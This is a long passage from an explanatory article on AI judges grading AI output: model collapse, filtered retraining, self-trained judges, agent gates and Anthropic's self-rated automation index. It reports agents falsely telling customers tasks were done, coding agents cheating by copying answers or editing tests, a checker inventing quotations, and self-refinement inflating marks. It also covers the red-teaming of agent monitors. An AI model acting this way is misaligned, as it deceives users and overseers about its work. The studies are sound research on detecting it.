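Developers also train new models on text that older models wrote, so a closed loop can run from one generation of models to the next. The simplest such loop involves no language model or judge. It starts with 100 numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Each round estimates the distribution's mean and variance from the current 100 numbers by maximum likelihood, then draws 100 new numbers from the estimated distribution.

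The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is too small on average, by a factor of 1 − 1/n for n numbers. After t generations,

expected variance = (1 − 1/n)ᵗ × original variance

With n = 100, the expected variance shrinks by 1% a generation, leaving about 37% after 100 generations. A typical chain loses more, because a few chains that happen to widen raise the average. Half of all chains keep less than about 13% of the variance. The mean also drifts, and after 100 generations its root-mean-square distance from the true mean is about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

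Dividing by n − 1 instead of n, the textbook correction, removes the bias but doesn't stop the shrinkage. A fall of 10% followed by a rise of 10% leaves 99% of the variance, so errors that cancel on average still reduce the variance in a typical chain, here to about 36% of its starting value after 100 generations. Rare outputs can disappear. An answer that makes up 1% of a model's outputs has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 100, and if it is absent, a new model that copies the sample's frequencies will never produce it.

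In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed that the same thing happens to generative models. Repeated training on unfiltered data produced by earlier models shifted the models' outputs away from the original distribution and eliminated some kinds of output. This is called *model collapse*, though the term still has no agreed formal definition. In their paper on self-referential introspection, Zhang and colleagues describe it as a loss of entropy that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. The chain of normal distributions fits that description because it uses the right kind of model throughout and loses variety only through sampling.

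### Keeping the original data

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that the error stays bounded if developers keep the original data and add each generation's synthetic data to it. In the normal example, suppose each new fit uses every number drawn so far, including the original 100. The expected variance after t generations is then the original variance times

(1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/(4n))(1 − 1/(9n)) … (1 − 1/(t²n))

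The losses shrink so quickly that, for n = 100, the expected variance never falls below 98.3% of the original, even though only 1% of the numbers are real by the hundredth generation. Early samples are close to the real data and have enough influence to keep later ones from drifting far.

But a larger pool of this kind is a poor replacement for more real data. After 100 generations it contains 10,000 numbers, and the estimated mean is still off by about 0.13 standard deviations. With 10,000 real numbers, the error would be about 0.01. This may help reconcile the accumulation result, which concerns only whether the error stays bounded, with work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that even a small share of synthetic data can do harm and that enlarging the training set then stops helping. Accumulation also requires keeping the original data and enlarging the training set with every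 generation.

### What a filter adds

A judge can remove bad samples before the next model trains on them. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) counts a model as collapsed if it performs worse than the generator that produced its training data. In one experiment, a generator produced 10 million solutions to arithmetic tasks, 50 times as many samples as it had trained on. A transformer trained on the unfiltered solutions was less accurate than the generator. The paper rates selection on a scale where random choice scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. With 10 million samples, the new model overtook the generator at a score of about 0.6, so on this task a filter only had to be somewhat better than chance, provided there was plenty of data to filter.

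Filtering for one generation is different from filtering for many. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, analyse the repeated version for linear regression, where an output y equals the inputs x multiplied by unknown coefficients, plus random noise. The judge has its own estimate c of those coefficients, and it accepts a data point if

|y − x·c| ≤ r‖x‖ + s

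Here r is the judge's margin of uncertainty about the coefficients and s is an allowance for noise. The model receives only information about which points the judge accepted, not the values of c or r. It refits its coefficients to the accepted points, generates new points and submits them to the judge.

Suppose the model has only one number to learn, whose true value is 10, and the judge's estimate is 10.3. The judge accepts any output within 1 of its estimate. Each model's outputs have a standard deviation of 1, and there are enough of them that chance plays no part. For two different starting models, the estimates are:

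| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.00 | 10.73 | 10.43 | 10.34 | 10.30 |
| 9.80 | 10.16 | 10.26 | 10.29 | 10.30 |

The poor model improves in every round, and its error falls from 2 to 0.3. The better model starts with an error of 0.2, improves to 0.16 in the first round, and then gets worse until its error is also 0.3. A test that stopped after one round would therefore suggest that filtering had helped both models.

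Yi and colleagues prove in general for their setting that the model's coefficients converge to the judge's estimate c, wherever the model started. A stricter judge only speeds up convergence. Close to the limit in the example, each round removes 71% of the remaining distance if the judge accepts outputs within 1 of its estimate, and 23% if it accepts outputs within 2. Early gains arise because filtering makes the model's estimate less variable, though it also pulls the estimate toward the judge's bias.

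The proof assumes that the judge never changes, that the true coefficients lie within its margin r, and that the number of accepted samples doesn't fall from round to round. It also arranges the inputs along fixed perpendicular directions to simplify the mathematics. These assumptions don't closely describe a language model, but Yi and colleagues also ran experiments with an image generator that had trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered images, its digits looked comparable to those of a generator trained on all 60,000. Without the filter, the images degenerated. The judge here has to supply information that the 500 images lacked, and Yi and colleagues describe it as a human or a better model.

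The amount of data also matters. In experiments on mathematical reasoning, *Spend Wisely* (2025) reports that a model trained on the same number of reward-filtered samples each round improved at first and then degraded. When the number increased each round, performance generally rose, and more smoothly, although some models still declined after very long training. A fixed filter can also reduce variety. Yi and colleagues cite an analysis in which repeatedly selecting outputs by reward leaves only the highest-scoring ones, much as training on majority votes can leave only one answer.

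### Teaching a judge with its own verdicts

If a model ends up only as good as its judge, the obvious next step is to improve the judge. Two methods from 2024 were designed to do this without new human labels. In Meta-Rewarding, by Tianhao Wu and colleagues, a model writes answers, judges them, and then judges its own judgments, so that training can favour better judgments as well as better answers. In Self-Taught Evaluators, by Tianlu Wang and colleagues, a model answers a question and an altered version of it. The second answer should be the worse reply to the original question, so the method labels it as worse and trains the judge on reasoning that reaches that verdict. The label is wrong whenever the second answer is actually better.

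*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese company Baidu, uses a judge's past verdicts to steady its current ones. The judge compares two answers eight times, and each verdict counts as −1 if it favours the first answer or +1 if it favours the second. The method adds the average of these verdicts to the average of the labels it assigned to the same pair earlier in training, and the sign of the total becomes the new label. For example, if five of the eight current verdicts favour the first answer, their average is −0.25. If three of four past labels favoured the second answer, their average is +0.5. The total is then +0.25, so the new label favours the second answer. A total of zero produces no reward.

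An evaluation gets a reward of 1 if it matches the label and -1 if it doesn't. A matching evaluation gets another 0.1 if its written critique is among the most similar to the other critiques. Across five benchmarks, this method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 70.9 to 73.5. Plain majority voting reached 71.7, and reinforcement learning on labeled data reached 72.5.

Surprisingly, the method did better than training on labels, and half of the gain came from the reward for similar critiques. That reward contains no evidence about which answer is better, since eight judgments based on the same mistake may well have similar critiques. Perhaps it makes the judge less erratic, so that the judge more often gives the verdict it would have reached on average. Past labels slow down changes in the judge's verdicts, whether those changes are right or wrong. Training lasted only four passes over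 the data, so these results can't rule out a later collapse.

### A judge that marks its own marking

*RecurSE* (Liu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar loop and measured when it began to fail. The judge reads an answer and a list of criteria, reasons about each criterion, and marks it YES or NO. It does this eight times for each answer. A second copy of the same model, the checker, then reads each evaluation and scores it from 0 to 4 for the accuracy of its verdicts and the clarity of its reasoning.

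That score is the judge's only reward. Training makes the evaluations that score above the average of the eight more probable. If all eight get the same score, the judge learns nothing from them. After each update, the checker receives the judge's new weights, so any improvement or flaw in judging should carry over to checking.

In an earlier design, the checker answered YES or NO, as the judge did. The checker's reward rose from 0.465 to 0.698 between steps 10 and 100, but the judge's accuracy rose by only 0.1 percentage points. The judge had become more inclined to write YES. The checker shared the judge's weights, so it had too, and its YES was the reward. When the checker gave scores from 0 to 4 instead, the reward rose by a similar amount and accuracy rose by 6.3 points. Liu and colleagues say this change removes one direct shortcut, but they don't claim it removes them all.

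To decide when to stop, they use 100 prompts with about 250 difficult criteria. A language model drafted the correct verdicts and people then verified them, which makes these labels less independent than labels people write without seeing a suggestion. The monitor combines two measurements:

V = (A + 2(1 − e))/3

A is the judge's accuracy on the criteria, and e is the checker's average error as a fraction of the scale. For example, an evaluation that gets half of its criteria right deserves a 2, so a checker that gives it a 3 has an error of 1/4. The checker's error counts double because training depends on the difference between two scores, both of which may be wrong. Every ten steps, the method calculates V and saves the model if V is the highest so far. Training continued to the end of its budget, so in practice the method used V to choose a version afterward.

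For Qwen3.5-9B, V was highest at step 130, while training ran to step 200. All figures are percentages except the correlation for summaries.

| Test | Source of labels | Before | Step 130 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult criteria (the monitor) | Drafted by a model, verified by people | 60.8 | 73.7 | 75.9 |
| All criteria for the same prompts | Panel of language models | 92.1 | 95.3 | 89.7 |
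| Medical answers (HealthBench) | Physicians | 82.5 | 85.9 | 82.9 |
| Pairs of answers (RubricBench) | Preference labels | 76.0 | 79.1 | 77.8 |
| Summaries (CheckEval) | Human ratings | 0.422 | 0.441 | 0.345 |
| Professional tasks (ProfBench) | Experts | 73.1 | 74.7 | 71.5 |

By step 130, the judge had improved on every test without seeing a true label in training. After that, it kept improving on the difficult criteria but got worse on everything else, including the other criteria for the same prompts. The checker's average error on the four-point scale fell from 1.64 to 1.03 points, then rose to 1.32. Late in training, the checker gave mediocre evaluations a 3 or a 4 and sometimes invented quotations to justify a high score.

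RecurSE is therefore a closed loop during training but not as a whole, because human-verified labels determine which version is kept. Neither the reward nor the judge's accuracy on the difficult criteria would have revealed the decline. Selecting by that accuracy would have meant keeping step 180, when scores on only two of the four held-out tests were still above their starting level.

The evidence for this particular monitor is weaker than the evidence that some monitor is necessary. Its value at step 130 was 0.742, with a 95% interval from 0.685 to 0.797. The published measurements imply a value of about 0.70 at step 200, which is inside that interval, though a prompt-by-prompt comparison might still show a difference. On Google's Gemma-4-E4B, choosing a step by accuracy alone would have given the same result as using the monitor. Gemma and the larger Qwen3.6-27B still scored above their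 starting levels on all four held-out tests when training ended, so only one of the three models showed a serious decline.

Liu and colleagues also measure how far each stopping rule falls short of the best version on each held-out test. The average shortfall was 1.2 points at step 130 and 5.5 at step 200. More than half of that difference comes from the summaries, where the calculation appears to treat a drop in correlation from 0.441 to 0.345 as 9.6 percentage points. Elsewhere, they warn readers not to compare the two scales.

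The RecurSE paper concludes that the checker needs to learn along with the judge. With the checker frozen at its starting weights, the judge's accuracy on the difficult criteria peaked at only 62.7%. The judge did better with a fixed 27-billion-parameter Qwen model as the checker, reaching 73.1% on the same criteria. This version also peaked slightly higher than RecurSE on RubricBench (79.9%) and clearly higher on summaries (0.471), where its advantage lasted to the end of training. It did worse than RecurSE on medical answers, falling to 79.8%, which was below its starting level.

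Finally, the 9-billion-parameter judge from step 130 labeled pairs of answers, and Qwen3.6-27B was trained on those preferences. The larger model's score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions with an answer key, rose from 80.9 to 81.5. Training on the untrained judge's preferences instead lowered it to 79.0. The 0.6-point gain is small, but using the trained judge avoided the 1.9-point drop.

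### Old judges and new generators

All these loops test a judge on roughly the kinds of output it trained on. In use, a judge also has to grade output from generators that did not exist when it was trained. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with olympiad-style mathematics problems. The older generators, released between June and October 2024, solved 17% to 26% of the problems, while the newer ones, released between September 2024 and March 2025, solved 42% to 50%.

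Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same generator, so a difference in style between generators could not give the answer away. An answer key determined which was right. The judge scored a point only if it picked the right answer in both orders, which random guessing would do a quarter of the time. For a judge built on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model and trained with direct preference optimization, the scores on new questions were:

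| Judge | Answers from older generators | Answers from newer generators |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8% | 38.0% |
| Trained on older generators | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| Trained on newer generators | 66.3% | 69.7% |

Singh and colleagues trained three judges with three methods each. In all nine cases, a judge trained on answers from older generators did worse on answers from newer ones, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this drop seems to come from the newer answers being harder to grade, because untrained judges also did 2.7 to 4.7 points worse on them. But when tested on the same newer answers, judges trained on newer generators scored 0.3 to 7.6 points higher than those trained on older ones, which shows that the age of the training data also matters.

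The reverse shift did less harm. When grading answers from older generators, judges trained on newer answers scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher than judges trained on older answers. A developer who can train only one judge should therefore usually train it on newer answers. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, updating the training data raised scores by 1.3 to 4.4 points, so how long a judge stays useful also depends on the subject.

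Training the old judge further on newer answers takes less compute than full retraining. Singh and colleagues describe this as a good compromise, but their raw scores are less encouraging. On the newer answers, further training recovered 3.3 of the 7.0 points that full retraining gained for the Llama judge, 0.7 of 4.4 for the 24-billion-parameter Mistral judge, and none for the smaller Mistral judge. The further training was shorter, which may explain part of the gap.

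New questions caused a larger drop than new generators did. The 24-billion-parameter judge trained on newer generators scored 79.1% on new answers to questions from its training set and 69.7% on questions it had never seen. A developer who tests a judge on questions from its training set will therefore overestimate how well it does on unseen ones, even if all the answers are new.

Replacing an old judge can change a generator's score even when its outputs have not changed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, study this on four datasets, using larger Qwen3 judges and successive releases of the MiniMax models. To compare a new generator with an old one, a developer has to grade both with the same judge, which means keeping the old outputs.

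Singh and colleagues trained every updated judge in their study using an answer key. Without a key, the old judge would have to supply the verdicts on new answers, and it is less accurate on those than on the answers it was trained on.

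## Agents that decide for themselves whether they have succeeded

A closed loop can also run without any training. Suppose someone leaves an agent to improve a website overnight. The agent rewrites a headline, decides the new one is better, keeps it and moves on to the next change. By morning it has made forty changes and written a note on why each one helped, but nobody has checked whether more visitors signed up.

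In each round of such a loop, the agent acts, a judge assesses the result, and a rule called the *gate* uses the verdict to keep the change or restore the previous version. Verdicts therefore determine which files and text the agent starts from in later rounds. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, report that major platforms now offer these loops as built-in features. In one version, a small model decides after every turn whether the agent has reached its goal. This model generally reads only the conversation, so if the agent writes that sign-ups rose, it can judge whether that sounds plausible but can't look up the number.

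### The dispute over self-correction

In March 2023 Aman Madaan and colleagues introduced Self-Refine, in which one language model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it. They reported gains over the model's first attempts. That October, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that without outside feedback such loops did not improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

Simple arithmetic shows how both results can be true. Let a be the share of answers that are right at the start, f the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it breaks. Then

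change in accuracy = (1 − a)f − ah

Suppose revision fixes 20% of wrong answers and breaks 5% of right ones. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 7.5 percentage points, but one that starts at 90% loses 2.5. Revision helps most when first attempts are poor, and it helps an accurate model only if the judge rarely rejects correct answers.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, asked whether rising marks in such a loop mean better work. They took 23 personal essays from college applications and used one model as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge marked the essay out of ten against a rubric and suggested changes, and the author then rewrote it. Three people with a background in the humanities then marked each version by the same rubric. Nobody marked two versions from the same sequence.

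With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the judge's scores started close to the human scores and then rose well above them, while the human scores stalled and fell in the last round. The human graders saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. They saw depth, detail and style either stop improving after the first round or decline toward the end. This resembles over-optimisation against a fixed reward model, although no weights changed.

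GPT-3.5 gave marks close to the human ones when it read each version without the earlier rounds, but not after it had taken part in the editing. The history shared by author and judge seems to matter, because the gap between the model's marks and the human ones appeared when both roles could see one earlier round and grew when both could see three. The gap was no longer statistically significant when one role saw more rounds than the other, though with 23 essays per setting a smaller gap could easily go undetected. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 also inflated its marks, but less, and the human marks for its later versions were rising too.

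Using a fresh copy of the judge for each round is therefore an easy precaution, but it won't help if the judge lacks the facts it needs.

### Repair loops with a judge that lacks the facts

The essay study relied on people's opinions of quality. The repair loops of *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* have an outside check instead, with a small text-comparison model as a fallback on factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B revised their own answers after reading Gemini 2.5 Flash's reports. Gemini either saw the material that the answer had to respect (the instruction, the source text or the mathematics problem) or did not. For comparison, the models also revised with no report at all, and with a report from the checker itself. These are the shares that passed after one round:

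| Report the model received | Instructions | Factual questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| No report, only "revise" | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| True errors from the checker | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The instruction test had 1,664 requirements, such as a word limit or a required keyword. When the models revised without a report, they fixed 98 violations and introduced 56. With reports from the judge that saw only the response, they fixed 90 and introduced 331, about six times as many. The judge had wrongly reported 185 of those 331 requirements as violated, and the models broke the rest while making other edits.

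That was a harsh test, because the judge didn't know what the user had asked for. In a later, more realistic run on 300 responses, the judge saw the user's request but not the rules on format and length, as if a developer had put those in separate standing instructions. The pass rate still fell by 8 points. With the judge that saw only the response, the pass rate on the same 300 responses fell with each of three rounds of feedback, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

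The mathematics results resemble those of Huang and colleagues. Llama began with 265 correct solutions out of 300, but when told only to revise them, it made 69 of the correct ones wrong. Only 35 were wrong at the start, so it would have ended with fewer correct solutions even if it had fixed all 35.

When Gemini was given the problem, it had all the material it needed to check the arithmetic, but its reports led to 23 repairs and 29 new errors. With the same material, Claude Haiku 4.5's reports raised accuracy by 5.7 points. Without it, Haiku's reports lowered scores on all three tests, as Gemini's had. A useful report required both the material and a judge capable of using it.

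Even a judge with the material may add little. On instructions, Gemini's advantage over simply asking the model to revise was about one point, and the paper doesn't claim that this advantage is real.

### One sign-up page under three gates

In the repair loops, developers could have shown Gemini the evidence it was missing. For many goals, that evidence doesn't exist until a change goes live. Park and Choi describe a consumer website that an agent ran for about six weeks, judging its progress by whether each cycle produced a new analysis. The agent accepted all 57 cycles that it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed at zero or flat. Park and Choi don't name the site and had no comparison group, so they present the case only as the motivation for an experiment.

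In the experiment, an agent edited the sign-up pages of a web app to attract more sign-ups from simulated visitors. The simulator read four properties of the live files: whether the page clearly asked the visitor to act, the size of the page, the number of steps to sign up, and the length of the text. A fixed formula turned these into a probability, and the simulator counted how many of a fixed group of imaginary visitors signed up. It reused the same random numbers throughout a run, so the count could change only if the files did. The agent and simulator ran on separate networks, and before each run the researchers confirmed that the agent could not reach a secret string on the simulator's side.

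Park and Choi compared three gates:

- **The agent's own claim.** The gate accepted any edit that the agent presented as an improvement.
- **A strong judge.** A more capable model read the agent's summary, the full files, the exact changes and its own earlier verdicts, but never the sign-up count. Its prompt told it to demand evidence, to reject by default, and to beware of decorative additions that make a page heavier.
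- **The simulated count.** The gate accepted an edit only if the number of sign-ups rose.

Each gate had three runs of six edits, which makes 54 edits in all. The agent claimed that every one was an improvement. In 56% of cases the count stayed the same or fell, and that share was the same under all three gates. The pages started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups. The counts of edits below follow from the published rates:

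| Gate | Edits accepted, of 18 | Harmful edits among them | Average sign-ups at peak | Average sign-ups at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own claim | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Strong judge | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Simulated count | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

One run that relied on the agent's own claim of success shows how the losses came about. The page began with 33 sign-ups. The agent removed two steps from the sign-up process, and the count rose to 47. A headline about benefits and a clear call to action raised it to 95, and removing a verification step raised it to 104. The agent then added customer endorsements, an email field on the landing page and a named testimonial, and the count fell to 98, then 97, then 91. It described all six edits as improvements. The first few fixed obvious faults, and for those the usual advice about web pages also worked in the simulator. Once those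 faults were gone, the agent kept following the same advice, and the count fell.

The strong judge accepted some harmful edits and rejected some useful ones. It accepted a restyled opening section with a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites that it flagged as breaking some links, although they would have added 15 and 16 sign-ups. Four of the nine edits it accepted were harmful, which is the 44% that Park and Choi report.

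This judge accepted five of the eight helpful edits and four of the ten harmful ones. Someone who picked nine of the 18 edits at random would do at least that well about a third of the time, so the sample is too small to show whether the judge was guessing or was moderately good.

Park and Choi then gave the same judge a task whose success was visible in the files. The page needed a form, an email field, a submit button, exactly three steps, and between 40 and 80 words of text. On this task, none of the edits the judge accepted were useless or harmful. Accepting edits on the agent's own claim of success still failed, since half of them brought no improvement. Park and Choi conclude that the judge had trouble on the first task because of the limits on what it could see, and that a more capable judge would not have solved the problem.

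The contrast supports that conclusion, but the edits were also harder to judge on the first task, where the judge had to predict the effect of a plausible change. The useless edits on the second task were mostly harmless extras, made after the page already met all five requirements, and a judge with a checklist can easily reject those.

The files for the first task also contained part of the answer. They included all four properties that the simulator used, and the judge could have counted the steps and the words, but it lacked the formula that turned those properties into sign-ups. A judge might learn part of that formula from the sign-up counts that followed earlier edits, but this one was given only its own past verdicts. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a judge would do with a record of past results, which would itself be a reference signal.

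### Limits of the sign-up experiment

The gate that used the simulated count could not make a mistake in this experiment, because it accepted an edit only when the count rose, and Park and Choi defined a mistake as accepting an edit when the count did not rise. For the same reason, the deployed page could never get worse by that measure. The informative results are the error rates of the other two gates and the difference in final sign-ups. With three runs per gate, Park and Choi don't claim that the order of the gates is stable.

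They also changed the definition of a mistake. Their draft plan counted only accepted edits that left the number of sign-ups unchanged. All three gates scored zero under that definition, because every bad edit that the first two accepted on this task had lowered the number. The new definition is more sensible, since harm is worse than no effect, and they report both versions. But they had not formally frozen the plan before collecting the data, and they describe the work, which used only one agent model, as a pilot.

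The size of the effect depends on the simulator's formula. If customer endorsements had attracted simulated visitors, the agent's later edits would have looked much better. Park and Choi reply that real websites behave similarly, citing research on online experiments in which most ideas that experts find plausible, perhaps two-thirds, bring no improvement or do harm. This research makes the direction of the result believable but does not support any particular percentage.

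The count itself was a questionable measure of success. Removing email verification raised it, so the third gate would reward the change. In one run, the strong judge rejected the agent's proposal to do this because it would inflate the number of unverified sign-ups. That rejection counted as an error in the experiment, though many website owners would have agreed with it. The last rise in the run that peaked at 104 is also doubtful, because it came from removing a verification step.

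Real sign-ups would also be noisy. Suppose a page gets 50 sign-ups from 1,000 visitors, and a change raises the expected number to 55. If the agent shows each version to a different 1,000 visitors, the new version will fail to get more sign-ups than the old one about a third of the time. A change with no effect will get more sign-ups nearly half the time. A gate that accepts any rise would therefore accept many useless edits, and a real deployment would need more visitors or a stricter test.

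Besides deciding which edits stayed, the third gate showed the agent the new count, which might have helped the agent choose better edits. Park and Choi repeated the runs without giving the agent the numbers, so it learned only whether each edit had been accepted. The average final count was 110.0, close to the 113.0 with full feedback. At this small scale, most of the third gate's benefit seems to have come from discarding bad edits.

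### False claims of success

The agent on the sign-up page could not have known the count, but agents also claim success when their own records contain evidence that they failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 customer-service conversations from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated requests about flights, shops and telephone service. A program compares the final state of the system with the correct state. In a *false success*, the agent might tell the customer that a refund is on its way when no refund exists.

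Of the 1,730 conversations in which the agents failed, 616 (36%) were false successes. Advani identified them by searching the closing messages for phrases that claim or deny completion. A human reader checked 200 cases and agreed with the labels in 91.5% of them. For someone who relies on the agent's word, the share of success claims that are false matters more than the share of failures reported as successes. If every successful conversation also ended with a claim of success, about 7% of the claims were false. That is far lower than on the sign-up page, where most claims of improvement were wrong. Part of the reason is that these agents usually succeeded.

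Advani then asked five models to judge from the transcript whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge's score was the probability that it rated a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The best score was 0.640, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it did not see the agent's closing message. Giving Sonnet the benchmark's task specification raised its score to 0.632, from 0.576 with the plain prompt. The transcripts contained much of the evidence, because they included the replies from the agent's tools, but the judges seem to have given more weight to confident wording. They rated agents that admitted failure as much more likely to have failed than agents that had failed and claimed success.

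Models that reason at length before answering did no better. As judges, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini peaked at 0.573 and 0.554. Among the agents, Qwen3-Max-Thinking had the highest rate of false successes, at 79% of its failures. It tended to reason that an action should have worked, without checking whether it had. But one model is weak evidence about reasoning models in general, and the rate for GPT-5.2 was only 13%. Advani also didn't test whether such models improve their answers by revising them, a question Huang and colleagues had asked about earlier models.

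Results from a second benchmark, AppWorld, are weaker evidence about judges than Advani suggests. The judges scored at most 0.54 when asked whether each agent had completed its task. Every agent in that comparison had failed; half had claimed success and half had admitted failure. A perfect judge would therefore have given both groups the same verdict and scored 0.5.

Advani recommends a small statistical classifier in place of a model judge. Trained on labeled conversations, it scored about 0.83 on new tasks from the words in the closing message. Advani also reports that when each method flags the most suspicious 10% of conversations, the classifier finds 72% of the false successes and the best judge finds 13%. The comparison is unfair because the two test sets had different rates of false successes. The published figures imply a rate of about 7% in the classifier's set and about 45% in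 the judge's, where even a perfect method that flagged 10% of conversations could have found only about 22% of the false successes.

The classifier still scored higher on the 0.5-to-1 scale, which doesn't depend on how common false successes are. But it requires true labels, and its score fell to 0.69 or less when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Rewriting admissions of failure in a confident style also changed its verdict in 20% to 25% of cases. The classifier had learned how false successes tend to sound in one setting, and it too didn't check whether the refund existed.

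### Where a text-reading judge did well

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports the most encouraging result for model judges. The study gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems, along with the test cases and the script that ran them, so an agent could cheat by copying the expected answers into its program or by editing the tests. Judges read the problem and the final program, and classified each solution as honest, a shortcut that works only on some inputs, or cheating.

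On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as a judge caught every known case of cheating and raised one false alarm across the submissions of two agents. GPT-4.1 as a judge made no mistakes. The judges also caught three Claude Code solutions that passed every test, including tests the researchers had kept hidden, but relied on shortcuts that would fail on other inputs. The hidden tests came from the same weak collection as the visible ones and covered too few cases, so a judge that read the program was more useful here than the independent check they provided.

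The evidence is still thin. The paper counts 12 confirmed cases of cheating, and its published rates imply that only four were on problems with sound tests. People mainly reviewed solutions that an automatic method had flagged and spot-checked the rest, so the count probably omits any cheating that every method missed. Gabor and colleagues expect detection to be harder in large codebases, and they cite another benchmark on which model judges did much worse with real software projects than with contest problems.

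Both of GPT-5's misses involved a problem with a faulty test case. The judge could recognise copied answers in the program it was reading, but it had not seen the test cases, so a program that deliberately gave the wrong answer to satisfy the faulty test looked like an honest mistake.

Park and Choi see the *EvilGenie* result as support for their own, and they are probably right. A model that judges text can work as a gate if the text contains the evidence needed to settle the question and the model knows which standard to apply. If the answer depends on a database, a hidden rule or the behaviour of visitors, the model has to rely on what usually happens. Before running anything, a developer can check for this problem by asking whether a careful person with the same material could reach a definite answer.

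Passing that test is not enough. Gemini had the complete arithmetic problems and still did more harm than good, and Advani's judges had the replies from the agent's tools. A developer needs true labels to find out whether a particular judge uses its evidence well.

It may be easier to let something other than the agent check the result. In tau2-bench's telephone-service tasks, both the agent and the simulated customer could check the state of the system, and 3% of the agents' failures were false successes, compared with 45% for flights and 47% for shops. Advani hypothesizes that the customer's access explains the lower rate, but this was only one type of task and it also differed from the others in other respects. The explanation is plausible, since a customer who can see that the phone still has no signal will not accept a message that it is fixed.

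## AI laboratories and research systems that assess their own work with AI

In September 2026 Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate, and people outside the company have no direct way to check it.

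### The R&D Automation Index

Anthropic calls the measure its R&D Automation Index. It uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Anthropic used internal work records, including Slack messages, to place its research tasks on this scale. It rated more than 90% of the work at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

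These figures put at least 64% of the work at AL3, one level below the work counted in the headline figure. The line between "close direction" and "supervision" is blurry, so two sensible raters could put the same task at different levels. If a rater moved a tenth of the AL3 work up a level, the 26% would become about 32%. If one rater applied the same standard to both months, that kind of leniency can't explain a rise from less than 1%. But if a newer model rated August more generously than an older model rated February, part of the rise would come from the change of rater.

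It is hard to predict whether a model will overrate or underrate its own contribution. Models often favour their own work, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked its own answers down when Yang and colleagues tested it. Incomplete records can also cause errors. If an engineer spends an hour repairing Claude's code and never mentions it, Claude appears in the record to have led the work, and a rater that reads only the record cannot detect the mistake. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges that the field lacks standard methods and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries a risk.

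An outside rating would measure these errors. Suppose independent engineers rated a random 200 of the tasks, talked to the staff who did them, and never saw Claude's ratings. If they judged that Claude had wrongly rated 16 tasks AL4 and missed 4 that belonged there, the estimate would fall by 12/200, or 6 percentage points, from 26% to 20%, give or take about four points.

Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An online monitor checks every action before it runs and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reads transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today gives the flagging rate as one or two transcripts per thousand, which implies that there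 are 50 to 100 million transcripts a week and that at most about one in a million reaches a person.

A low blocking rate can mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses most bad behaviour. To tell which, someone has to plant bad actions and count how many the monitor catches. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists a "red-teaming" of Anthropic's internal monitoring among its projects for March 2026. In red-teaming, testers attack a system deliberately, so they know which actions were bad.

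### Automated alignment researchers

The index estimates how much research Claude does, but not how good that research is. Anthropic has tried to measure quality in one area. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

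Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature and its peers' results, and wrote a program that trained a small open model for about half an hour. A separate evaluator scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks and posted the result on a leaderboard. For each benchmark the score was

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

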